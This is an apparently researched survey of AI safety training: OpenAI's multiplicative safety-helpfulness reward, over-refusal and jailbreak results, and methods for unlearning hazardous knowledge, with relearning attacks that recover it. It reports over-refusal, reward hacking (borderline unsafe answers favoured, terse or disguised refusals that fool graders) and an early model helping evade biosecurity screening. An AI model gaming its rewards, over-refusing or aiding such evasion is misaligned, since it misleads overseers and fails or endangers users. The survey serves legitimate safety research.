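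The first is SFT. Developers put the safety policy for the relevant category into the prompt, along with an instruction to consult it, and record the reasoning and answer of an existing model. A judge model removes unsafe answers. The new model then learns to reproduce the rest from the original prompt, without seeing the policy. The instruction asks for one of three responses:

- A direct answer, if the request is harmless.
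- A safe completion, if the content is restricted but not entirely forbidden. The model gives general guidance without operational detail.
- A refusal with redirection, if even a partial answer would be unsafe. The model briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with two reward models, each of which reads the prompt and the final answer. One gives a safety score $s$, from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance, with values in between for minor or borderline violations. The other gives a helpfulness score $h$, also from 0 to 1. A response can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's underlying interests, for example with a well-explained refusal and a useful alternative. The reward is the product

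$$r = h \cdot s$$

TARS uses one reward for prompts labelled harmful and another for prompts labelled harmless. Safe-completion training uses the same reward formula for every safety-related prompt, which helps when the user's intent is unclear from the prompt.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old policy, the model had to refuse if the user seemed to be asking for instructions for wrongdoing. The decision now depends on whether the response would make wrongdoing materially easier. For example, the model can answer a question about how car thieves operate with an overview of commonly known methods. The request still matters if a user openly states an intention to do harm, in which case the model should refuse even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

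### What the product rewards

Suppose a user asks a dual-use chemistry question and the policy samples four responses. The scores below are invented, and the last column shows what a simple sum would give.

| Response | h | s | h · s | h + s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Safe partial answer with alternatives | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 1.70 |
| Full answer with dangerous detail | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
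| Borderline answer with a little too much detail | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 1.75 |

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores gives the dangerous answer no reward, however helpful it is, and gives the bare refusal very little, so training strongly pushes the policy from refusing toward answering safely. If the scores are added instead, the dangerous answer keeps all its points for helpfulness and gets almost as much reward as the bare refusal.

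But the borderline answer beats the safe one under both formulas. The product does not treat safety as a strict limit, because a small loss of safety can pay for itself with a larger gain in helpfulness. If the best fully safe response has helpfulness $h_0$, a more helpful response with scores $h_1$ and $s_1$ earns more whenever

$$s_1 > \frac{h_0}{h_1}$$

Here the threshold is 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. It is lower for requests where a safe response can't help the user much. If the best safe response to a plainly malicious request is a polite refusal with $h_0 = 0.3$, a partial answer with $h_1 = 0.6$ earns a higher reward whenever its safety score is above 0.5. The incentive to violate the policy slightly is therefore strongest on the requests where developers least want violations.

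Developers could remove the incentive by setting the reward to zero for any violation, or weaken it by raising $s$ to a higher power. With $h \cdot s^2$, the borderline answer would score 0.61 and lose. But with a strict cutoff, if every sampled response breaks the policy, they all score zero, and training can't steer the model from severe violations towards mild ones as it can with the graded score.

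The product also gives a bare refusal and a dangerous answer the same score, zero, if the grader gives the refusal no credit for helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues avoid this as long as their grader gives some credit for a clear, reasoned refusal.

Other developers add separate reward terms and have to choose their weights. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trains models that handle images and text to ask clarifying questions. Its reward adds points for safety, helpfulness and brevity, and subtracts points for refusing harmless requests. In early experiments, when the weights for safety and over-refusal were about equal, the model swung between refusing too much and complying unsafely. The final version gives safety a much larger weight. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) rewards responses to sensitive prompts with up to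 0.5 for safety and another 1.0 for not refusing, so a safe answer gets three times the reward of a safe refusal. Multiplying the scores requires no such weights, but it fixes the trade-off between them, because halving either score halves the reward.

### What changed in the trained models

Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completion training in two ways. In a controlled experiment, they trained two models similar to o4-mini, one with each method, and kept the architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training the same. They also compared two production models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides their safety training.

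They tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each. A reasoning model classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious, judged whether each response was safe, and rated the helpfulness of the safe responses from 1 to 4.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose a little on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. In production, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

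The large gain on malicious prompts comes partly from how the scale scores refusals. A bare refusal gets 1, a response that teaches the user about safety gets 2, and one that offers suitable alternatives gets 3. A model that has learned to add alternatives to its refusals will gain a point or two even if malicious users don't want the alternatives.

Human ratings are a better check. For 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five people compared the two models' responses without knowing which model wrote which and without seeing OpenAI's policy. The first row below shows the share of responses they rated safe or borderline safe, the second shows the average safety rating on a scale from 0 to 3, and the third shows how often they rated each model's response as more helpful.

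| Human rating | Refusal training | Safe-completion training | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Average safety | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| Helpfulness wins | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

In the controlled comparison, the raters saw a clear gain in helpfulness and a small gain in safety. Safe-completion training also reduced the share of responses in the lowest safety category by a third. The raters had experience in office work but not necessarily in chemistry or computer security, so they may have missed technical details that would help an expert do harm.

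Failures also became less severe. Yuan and colleagues gave the models 620 prompts related to biological weapons, some of which only looked dangerous. In the controlled comparison, the two models were equally safe, and safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about half a point. In the production comparison, a grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe responses overall, so its rate of moderately or highly harmful responses across all the prompts was at most about a third of o3's.

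In one result from the controlled comparison, however, safe-completion training made the model slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures are probably minor. Partial credit for borderline answers would produce this pattern of more minor violations and fewer serious ones. The change of policy could also produce it, because a model allowed to give general information will sometimes give slightly too much.

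### How much of the gain comes from the reward

The controlled comparison is good evidence that safe-completion training as a whole works better than the refusal training it replaced. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new reward, because the method also introduced a new policy on illicit behaviour and trained the model on new example answers with three kinds of response instead of two. Separating these effects would have required training a model on the new examples while rewarding correct refusals, or on the old examples with the new reward, and Yuan and colleagues don't report either experiment.

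The TARS experiments suggest that the exact reward formula may matter less than whether the reward includes helpfulness at all. Besides mixing in harmless prompts, Kim and colleagues tried scoring responses to harmful prompts with the general preference model instead of the safety classifier. The two approaches gave similar trade-offs between safety and refusals, though mixing in harmless prompts gave a wider range of them. The TARS models were far smaller than OpenAI's, and neither approach multiplied a safety score by a helpfulness score.

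Most of the evidence from OpenAI also comes from model graders that apply standards close to the ones used in training. A policy that has learned to score well with one such grader may score well with a similar one without giving better answers, as happened with written rubrics. The human ratings are less vulnerable to this problem, and they show a change in the same direction.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows that the gains don't extend to every kind of harmful request. In difficult conversations, GPT-5's faster model, gpt-5-main, did significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, on violent and nonviolent illicit requests, an improvement OpenAI credits to safe-completion training. It did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual exploitation violations to be minor. A partial answer to an illicit request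 can be valuable because such requests are often dual-use, but there is much less to gain from partially answering a request for threats.

Rewarding safe answers did not by itself make gpt-5-main harder to jailbreak than GPT-4o. The two models resisted known jailbreaks about equally well. On prompts about nonviolent crime, for example, gpt-5-main stayed safe 93.4% of the time and GPT-4o 93.7%.

### Over-refusal and safe completion in 2026

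OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the "safe completion rate" as its main safety metric for challenging prompts. The metric measures whether the model's response and actions stay within the policy, so even a bare refusal would count as a safe completion. OpenAI therefore measures helpfulness on legitimate requests separately, and reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on both measures. Astra was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add excessive caveats.

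OpenAI chose the test conversations because earlier models had handled them badly, so the scores are weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Astra also received other changes, including new training against jailbreaks, so we can't tell whether the reward caused the improvement. OpenAI now applies the same standard to agents, checking whether a model's actions are safe as well as its text.

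Anthropic reports very low over-refusal rates for its Claude models on its own tests. In 2025, it found that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of benign requests and Claude Opus 4 refused 0.05%, a difference within the margin of error. Opus 4.1 also responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that broke the rules, compared with 97.27% for Opus 4. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the model's over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model. It also reports a new weakness in some conversations about reducing harm, such as safer drug use, where the answers were longer and more detailed than they should have been.

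Such low averages don't mean that the problem of dual-use requests is solved. OpenAI offers security researchers a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026), it completed 95% of the researchers' requests in OpenAI's test, while the standard GPT-5.6 with its guardrails completed 1.5%. A working exploit is as useful for attacking a flaw as for fixing it, so there may be no partial answer that is both safe and useful. A grader that sees only the text can't resolve this, but a developer can give verified users a different model. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

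Some requests have no acceptable answer, and developers still want models to refuse them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of whether the model would help someone evade the screening meant to stop the misuse of biology. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused when OpenAI's external biological filters were switched off, although earlier models tested the same way had refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

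## Unlearning: pushing down the likelihood of the text to be forgotten

A model that refuses dangerous requests still holds the dangerous knowledge in its weights, and a jailbreak or further training may bring it out. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge. Developers also use it on private or copyrighted text, partly because laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data deleted.

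Developers choose a forget set, whose influence they want to remove, and a retain set, on which the model should perform as well as before. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal strictly, as a model that behaves like one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Retraining would achieve this exactly but takes too much compute for a large model, so developers fine-tune the existing model on a loss that they hope will have the same effect.

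### Why the lowest likelihood is the wrong target

Training made the forget text more likely, so the obvious remedy is to run training backwards. Gradient ascent raises the usual prediction loss on the forget set, which is the same as minimizing

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}[\log \pi(y|x)]$$

Minimizing the likelihood of the forget text stops a model from reciting it, but it doesn't directly target the behavior of a model retrained without that text. A retrained model doesn't give the text the lowest possible probability. It can predict part of an author's biography that it wasn't trained on, because it has learned English and how biographies usually go. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured the likelihood of the forgotten answers under a retrained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and found that it varied widely from answer to answer. The correct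 likelihood therefore differs for each text, and gradient ascent has no way to stop at it.

Lu and colleagues give an example from TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The question asks which of a writer's books best shows the influence of a father who was a radiologist. The original model named the right book. The retrained model, which is the ideal for unlearning, made up a plausible title, "The X-Ray of Shadows", and a collapsed model only repeated the word "keen". Under the original model, the log-likelihoods of these three answers were −0.007, −1.0 and −1.5. Minimizing likelihood therefore favors gibberish over the ideal model's answer. Gradient ascent, which pushes this likelihood down, is a surrogate, and Lu and colleagues propose replacing it with a reinforcement learning reward.

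### An objective with no floor

The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so gradient ascent can always push it lower. Suppose the model chooses between two answers, and the one to be forgotten has probability $\sigma(z)$. The slope of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $1-\sigma(z)$, which approaches 1 as the probability approaches zero. Each step therefore keeps lowering $z$ by about the same amount, long after the model has stopped giving that answer. Because the model uses the same weights for all text, these steps also damage its other abilities.

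Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. They tested gradient ascent on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat, using a statistical test for differences between the unlearned model and a retrained one. A p-value above 0.05 meant the test found no clear difference. When the model had to forget 1% of TOFU's authors, gradient ascent did best at the sixth training step and then got drastically worse. With 5% or 10% of the authors, its p-value never passed 0.05.

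Developers usually add an ordinary prediction loss on the retain set, a combination known as gradient difference. This helps, but not reliably. Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025), in *SIMU*, applied it to two models on TOFU. OLMo-1B's accuracy on general world facts fell from 48.7% to 0.9%. LLaMA2-7B kept most of its general knowledge but still answered 72.8% of the forget questions correctly, down from 85.3%. The results also depend on the optimizer. With one that takes the curvature of the loss into account, OLMo-1B kept 38.5% accuracy on world facts and forgot slightly more of the target.

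### How NPO slows the damage

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which DOOR uses to penalize harmful text, comes from DPO. A forget set contains only unwanted responses, so Zhang and colleagues drop the preferred response from DPO's loss. Let $r$ be the text's probability relative to the original model, $\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. The loss is then

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\log r) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^\beta)$$

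which can't fall below zero. Its slope with respect to $\log r$ is

$$\frac{2r^\beta}{r^\beta+1}$$

The original model is fixed, so $\log r$ and $\log\pi$ have the same gradient. NPO's gradient is therefore the gradient-ascent gradient with each example multiplied by this weight. At the start, $r = 1$ and the weight is 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, after the text's log-probability has fallen by 50 nats, $r^\beta$ is $e^{-5}$ and the weight is about 0.013, whereas under gradient ascent it would still be 1. If $\beta$ is close to zero, $r^\beta$ stays near 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

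If the log-probability falls at a rate equal to the weight, gradient ascent takes 50 units of time to lower it by 50 nats and 100 units to lower it by 100. For the same drops, NPO takes about 760 and about 110,000 units. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a simple classifier, the parameters' distance from their starting point grows linearly with time under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO.

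On TOFU, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that passed the 0.05 threshold when forgetting 10% of the authors while keeping most of the model's general ability. With retuned weights on the two losses, it passed even when the forget set was 90% of the data. Adding the retain loss also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent but wrong answers, as a retrained model would.

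NPO is still a surrogate. Its loss is lowest when $r$ is zero, not when the text is as likely as it would be under the retrained model, so NPO only slows overshooting. TOFU may also overstate how well these methods work, because researchers add its facts by fine-tuning just before they remove them. In tests on models that handle images and text, *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that facts added this way disappeared within the first pass over the forget set, while knowledge from pretraining faded much more slowly.

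### SimNPO

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, trace a weakness of NPO to its use of the original model as a reference. NPO weights each text by how far its likelihood has fallen from its value under the original model, so a text that model barely knew gets pushed down as hard as one it had memorized. The weights also all equal 1 at the start, so they don't restrain the early steps.

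Their method, SimNPO, drops the original model and uses the average log-probability per token:

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y|x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ is an adjustable margin. With $\gamma = 0$, differentiating gives a weight of $\frac{2}{|y|}\cdot\frac{a}{a+1}$, where $a = \pi(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}$. Suppose $\beta = 2.5$ and two texts have equal length. Before dividing by $|y|$, a memorized text with an average log-probability of −0.1 nats per token has a weight of 0.88, while a barely known text at −2 nats per token has a weight of 0.013. Training therefore concentrates on the text the model still knows.

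Fan and colleagues report that SimNPO came closer than NPO to a retrained model on TOFU, especially on strongly memorized answers. But in a later comparison, *BLADE* (2026) found that SimNPO leaked more of the forgotten information than NPO. After a 3-billion-parameter model had unlearned 1% of the authors, a judge model rated the leakage in its answers from 0 to 2. NPO scored 1.23, gradient ascent 1.34 and SimNPO 1.83. The two papers used different measures, and a model can be statistically similar to a retrained one and still reveal some of the facts.

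### Scrambling internal representations

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the text's probability out of the loss. It acts on the model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. For each token of the forget text, RMU adds the loss

$$\lVert h - c\,u \rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $u$ is a fixed random vector and $c$ sets its size. A second term keeps the activations on retain text close to their original values. The forget loss has a floor of zero, so it can't run away as gradient ascent does. But a random vector has nothing to do with what an ignorant model would compute, which makes RMU an even more indirect surrogate.

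In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B. They used questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and questions about the dates of historical events. RMU cut accuracy on biology questions from 64.0% to 26.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It also cut the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 65.1% to 45.5%.

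### Whether the knowledge is gone

A model may stop producing a fact without losing it. To test for this, researchers briefly train the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and then ask it about others. The training facts don't contain the answers to those questions, so if accuracy on them rises sharply, the model must have kept the other facts in its weights.

Xiao and colleagues ran this test on RMU and on a more robust combination of methods they developed. All figures are percentage accuracy on the facts left out of the further training.

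| Facts | Original model | After RMU | RMU, after further training | Robust method | Robust method, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Dates of events | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

With RMU, between 60% and 90% of the lost accuracy came back.

*Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared several unlearning methods on facts about real people, using Llama-3.2-3B. Every method reduced accuracy on the facts to be forgotten from 92% to 0%. After further training on a tenth of those facts, it returned to 48% with gradient difference and 53% with RMU, but only 8% with NPO. However, NPO had also removed far more than its target, reducing accuracy on facts the model was supposed to keep from 89% to 56%. *Erase or Hide?* (2025), which used the same benchmark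 and model size, concluded that NPO and the other common methods suppress knowledge only superficially.

The 0% is a sign that these models don't behave like retrained ones, because a model that had never learned the facts would get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing.

Even harmless training can undo unlearning. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models on general instructions that contained none of the forgotten facts, accuracy rose to 33% with gradient difference and 14% with RMU. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes such failures mainly to similarities in sentence structure between the new training text and the forgotten text.

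A better output objective would not solve this. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tests the ideal one, which is to match the outputs of a model that never saw the unwanted data. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then fine-tuned the first until its outputs matched the second's almost perfectly on both languages. Yet with further training, the first model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. An experiment with arithmetic gave the same result. Two models can behave identically and still differ in what their weights contain, so no loss that scores only outputs can guarantee that the knowledge is gone.

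When Lee and colleagues trained a new, randomly initialized model to imitate the English-only model, it learned Korean about as slowly as that model did, because imitation passes on behaviour but not hidden knowledge. Training a new model to imitate an unlearned one also made the unlearning much more durable. A variant that uses less compute partly randomizes the unlearned model's weights, then trains the result to imitate the unlearned model. At its strongest setting, this variant was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute.

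Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation of why suppression reverses so easily. A model's activations vary a lot along a few directions and only a little along many others. Unlearning mostly changes the few dominant directions, and further training often reverses more than 90% of that change. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive that the share recovered along a direction with variance $\sigma^2$ after $T$ steps is about

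$$1 - e^{-c\sigma^2 T}$$

for some constant $c$. By the time a dominant direction has recovered 99% of its change, one with a hundredth of the variance has recovered only 4.5%. The robust method in the table therefore removes the dominant directions from the loss, so that training has to change the minor ones. It also filters the gradients in a similar way, which was an earlier idea and accounts for most of the gain. On cybersecurity, accuracy after further training was 55.8% without either step, 37.2% with filtered gradients and 31.6% with both. MMLU stayed within a point of the original. These results hold for a limited amount of further training, and a longer attack could recover more.

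### Training a model to resist recovery

Tamper-resistance training makes resistance to relearning part of the objective. Developers fine-tune a copy of the unlearned model on the forgotten facts and record how its weights change. They apply the same change to the model they are defending, then train that model to keep the facts suppressed despite the change. A second loss preserves the model's behaviour on the retain set.

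This objective is closer to what developers want, but a model can also satisfy it by becoming bad at learning anything, including the forgotten facts. Li and colleagues trace the problem to the reference model in the second loss. If the reference is the model before the weight change, the loss penalizes everything that ordinary learning alters, and training reverses it. They instead apply the same weight change to the reference, so that the effects shared by both models cancel out and the loss penalizes only what the defence adds.

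They tested this on TOFU with Llama-3.2-3B. The middle column shows how much of the forgotten answers' wording the model reproduced after further training. Immediately after gradient difference, it reproduced 19.3%. The last column shows how well the model learned an unrelated task, sorting news stories by topic.

| Training | Forgotten wording recovered (%) | Accuracy on new task (%) |
|---|---|---|
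| Gradient difference alone | 45.4 | 82.0 |
| With resistance training, unchanged reference | 23.9 | 78.9 |
| With resistance training, updated reference | 25.0 | 85.2 |

The two versions of resistance training resist recovery equally well, but the new task shows that one does so partly by making the model harder to train.

How well the defence works also depends on the unlearning method. With RMU on TOFU, the same training reduced the recovered wording only from 88.0% to 52.3%. The defence prepares a model for the kinds of further training that developers simulate, so an attacker who tries something different may have more success.

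### Removing the data before pretraining

Developers can also keep the model from learning the material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two blocklist terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, used for the last stage of training, a classifier checked the flagged documents and put back those it judged harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

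The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what the post-training defences withstood. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly defeated representation rerouting, which had done well against jailbreaks. In a separate comparison, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found that a model unlearned with RMU regained the ability within 50 steps of further training, whereas a strictly filtered model needed 350.

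Gradient ascent is useful during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data, then used some of the removed text for one step of gradient ascent after every 50 ordinary training steps. They measured how many million tokens of medical text each model had to be trained on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Token filtering hides individual medical words instead of removing whole documents.

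| Model size (parameters) | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, gradient ascent made medical knowledge 20 times as hard to acquire as filtering alone did, and the loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than with no filtering. The same objective wrecks a finished model. Here, the ordinary training steps between the ascent steps probably repair the damage to everything except medicine, because they include almost no medical text.

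The absolute numbers are small, since 2 million tokens is very little text. They also aren't comparable with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, which used larger models and measured accuracy on questions instead of prediction loss. On medical questions, the advantage over token filtering disappeared by the end of a longer attack. Nobody has yet shown whether the benefit keeps growing in models as large as those companies deploy.

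Filtering only works for material that developers know they want to exclude before training. *Pristine Models* (2026) found that, in image generators, isolating unwanted concepts during pretraining worked better than removing them later, but it notes that restrictions identified afterwards will still require unlearning. A filtered model can also use dangerous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding representation rerouting prevented this, but no combination of defences they tested withstood an attacker who could both train the model further and supply the text.

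## Unlearning: four reward designs for the same forgetting goal

Reinforcement unlearning scores the answers a model writes instead of the likelihood of a fixed text. Developers ask the model about the material it should forget, sample several answers to each question, and use GRPO or a similar algorithm to reinforce the ones that score well. A good grader can penalize answers that reveal this material in any wording, whereas a likelihood loss directly lowers only the probability of the sentences in the forget set.

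Unlike gradient ascent, this approach also has a stopping point, because the reward has no further effect once every answer in a group passes. But like other objectives that score only outputs, it can leave the knowledge in the weights.

Developers also have to decide what the model should write in place of the forgotten information. A model retrained without the data would probably guess or admit ignorance. Researchers have variously rewarded refusals, answers that avoid certain words, and general answers about the surrounding topic.

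### Rewarding refusals

*RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) treats unlearning as learning which questions to refuse. It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on refusals, then uses reinforcement learning on two sets of questions. One set is about the person to forget, such as the novelist Stephen King. The other contains matching questions in which a language model has replaced King with someone else, such as J.K. Rowling. For a question about King, an answer earns half a point each for matching a refusal template and mentioning King. For a question about Rowling, it earns half a point each for not refusing and for overlapping enough with the wording of the original model's answer.

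Refusal is a surrogate for forgetting here. It also reveals what the model was supposed to forget, because the model scores highest when it names the person and refuses to discuss them.

The researchers tested RULE on RWKU, a benchmark of knowledge about 200 famous people. The forget score measures how much of the expected answer's wording the model reproduces on fill-in-the-blank items, ordinary questions and adversarial prompts. The retain score measures the same thing for related facts that the model should keep. The naturalness score averages automated ratings of how readable, helpful and truthful the answers about the forgotten person were. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B, with all scores out of 100.

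| Training | Forget (lower is better) | Retain | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 | 40.7 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 | 34.0 |
| NPO with a KL penalty on retain data | 45.4 | 77.6 | 72.8 |
| RULE | 27.7 | 73.7 | 89.1 |
| RULE, SFT stage only | 57.1 | 77.4 | 73.4 |
| RULE, no SFT stage | 71.4 | 85.2 | 65.7 |
| RULE, unrelated questions instead of matching ones | 19.9 | 23.6 | 25.4 |

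Of the complete methods, RULE produced the most forgetting, using about 12% of the forget data that gradient ascent and NPO used. Without the matching questions (last row), the model also refused questions it should have answered, much as models did when developers rewarded safety alone.

A later comparison did not reproduce RULE's lead over NPO. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports forget scores, where lower means more forgetting, of 31.5 for NPO and 32.5 for RULE on the same model, with almost identical retain scores. On Qwen2.5-7B, NPO forgot more than RULE (39.7 against 43.5) but retained less (41.8 against 49.6).

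### Rewarding the absence of listed words

Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026) introduced PURGE in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*. It uses a simple program as the grader. The researchers ask the model questions about a person, use GPT-4 to extract names and terms associated with that person from the answers, then check the list and keep the 50 most descriptive entries. During GRPO, an answer scores 1 if it contains none of the entries and 0 if it contains any. The method needs neither the original training data nor a judge model during training.

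On RWKU with Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters), PURGE lowered the forget score from 0.54 to 0.44, averaged over the three kinds of question on a scale from 0 to 1. The model forgot more with PURGE than with gradient ascent, which reached 0.51, but less than with NPO, which reached 0.31. PURGE left the score on related facts at 0.52, whereas NPO reduced it to 0.44. PURGE's forget set for each person was also 22 times smaller than NPO's, not counting the answers that the model generates during training.

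Zaradoukas and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage to other abilities. If the KL divergence between the unlearned and original models is $D$, the average of any score between 0 and 1 can change by at most

$$\sqrt{D/2}$$

They measured a divergence of about 0.05 nats, which gives a limit of 0.16. The limit applies only to the kind of prompts used to measure the divergence, so a small value on questions about one person doesn't guarantee that the model is unchanged on other prompts.

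A word list is a surrogate for the facts developers want to suppress. An answer about a family snowed in at a haunted hotel would reveal the plot of King's *The Shining* even if it contained no listed term. Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge that their reward misses such paraphrases, and that the model may still hold the knowledge in a form that is harder to retrieve.

### One setup, four rewards

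RULE and PURGE use different models and data as well as different rewards. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez, 2026) isolates the effect of the reward by changing only the reward in its GRPO setup.

They also defined the wanted behaviour more fully. If a user asks which martial art Bruce Lee created, the model should give useful information about martial arts in general, without revealing anything specific to Lee or simply refusing. This goal concerns the model's behaviour and does not require it to match a retrained model.

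The researchers used instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each of ten famous people, including Karl Marx and Serena Williams, they trained a separate copy to forget that person, using one of four rewards:

- The word-list reward is 1 if the answer contains none of PURGE's terms for that person, and 0 otherwise.
- The anti-refusal reward is also 0 if the answer contains a listed term. Otherwise it is $0.4 + 0.6N$, where $N$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer is not a refusal. An obvious refusal therefore earns about 0.4 and an ordinary answer about 1.
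- The rubric reward is 0 if the same classifier detects a refusal. A judge model, GPT-5.4-nano, assesses the remaining answers. An answer earns 0 if it reveals anything specific to the person, 0.1 if it reveals nothing but is still organized around them, and 1 if it is useful and covers the related broader topic. Answers with other faults earn between 0 and 0.6.
- The refusal reward is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer is a refusal.

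Only the rubric measures the whole goal. The word-list reward uses a surrogate to measure suppression alone. The anti-refusal reward adds a rough measure of usefulness. The researchers included the refusal reward as a contrast because it conflicts with their goal.

Before reinforcement learning, they briefly trained each model with SFT on examples of general answers. They then evaluated the finished models on 60 unseen questions about each person. A second judge model, GPT-5.6-luna, labelled each answer for several properties, and an answer could have more than one. The table shows the share of the 3-billion-parameter model's answers with each property, and the change in its RWKU forget score on a scale from 0 to 1. All figures are medians across the ten people.

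| Training | Helpful on the broader topic | Reveals facts about the person | Refuses or avoids the topic | Change in RWKU forget score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.958 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0 |
| SFT only | 0.950 | 0.892 | 0.083 | −0.083 |
| Word-list reward | 0.600 | 0.325 | 0.733 | −0.316 |
| Anti-refusal reward | 0.950 | 0.450 | 0.325 | −0.217 |
| Rubric reward | 0.983 | 0.017 | 0.825 | −0.218 |
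| Refusal reward | 0.067 | 0.000 | 1.000 | −0.261 |

The rubric was the only reward that produced helpful answers with little leakage, and it did so at every model size. Of the answers from models trained with it, 98% to 99% were helpful on the broader topic and 1% to 3% revealed facts about the person.

### The shortcut each reward allowed

A model can most easily avoid listed words by writing very little. With the word-list reward, the two smallest models refused or avoided the topic in about 98% and 99% of answers and were almost never helpful. The 7-billion-parameter model mostly kept answering, but 50% of its answers still revealed facts about the person. Balbastre and colleagues point out that aliases, paraphrases and related concepts can get past the list.

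The anti-refusal reward made refusing less rewarding but did not improve the word list. Models trained with it gave general information and also revealed facts in 31% to 58% of answers, depending on model size.

Some models also refused in ways that the classifier did not recognize. In a run without the SFT stage, the researchers asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model how the Industrial Revolution had influenced Marx. It replied with three paragraphs about its guidelines, its ethical boundaries and an "Edict on Maintaining Internet Information Security". The answer contained no listed terms and met the classifier's criteria for a non-refusal, so a reward meant to discourage refusals had reinforced this one.

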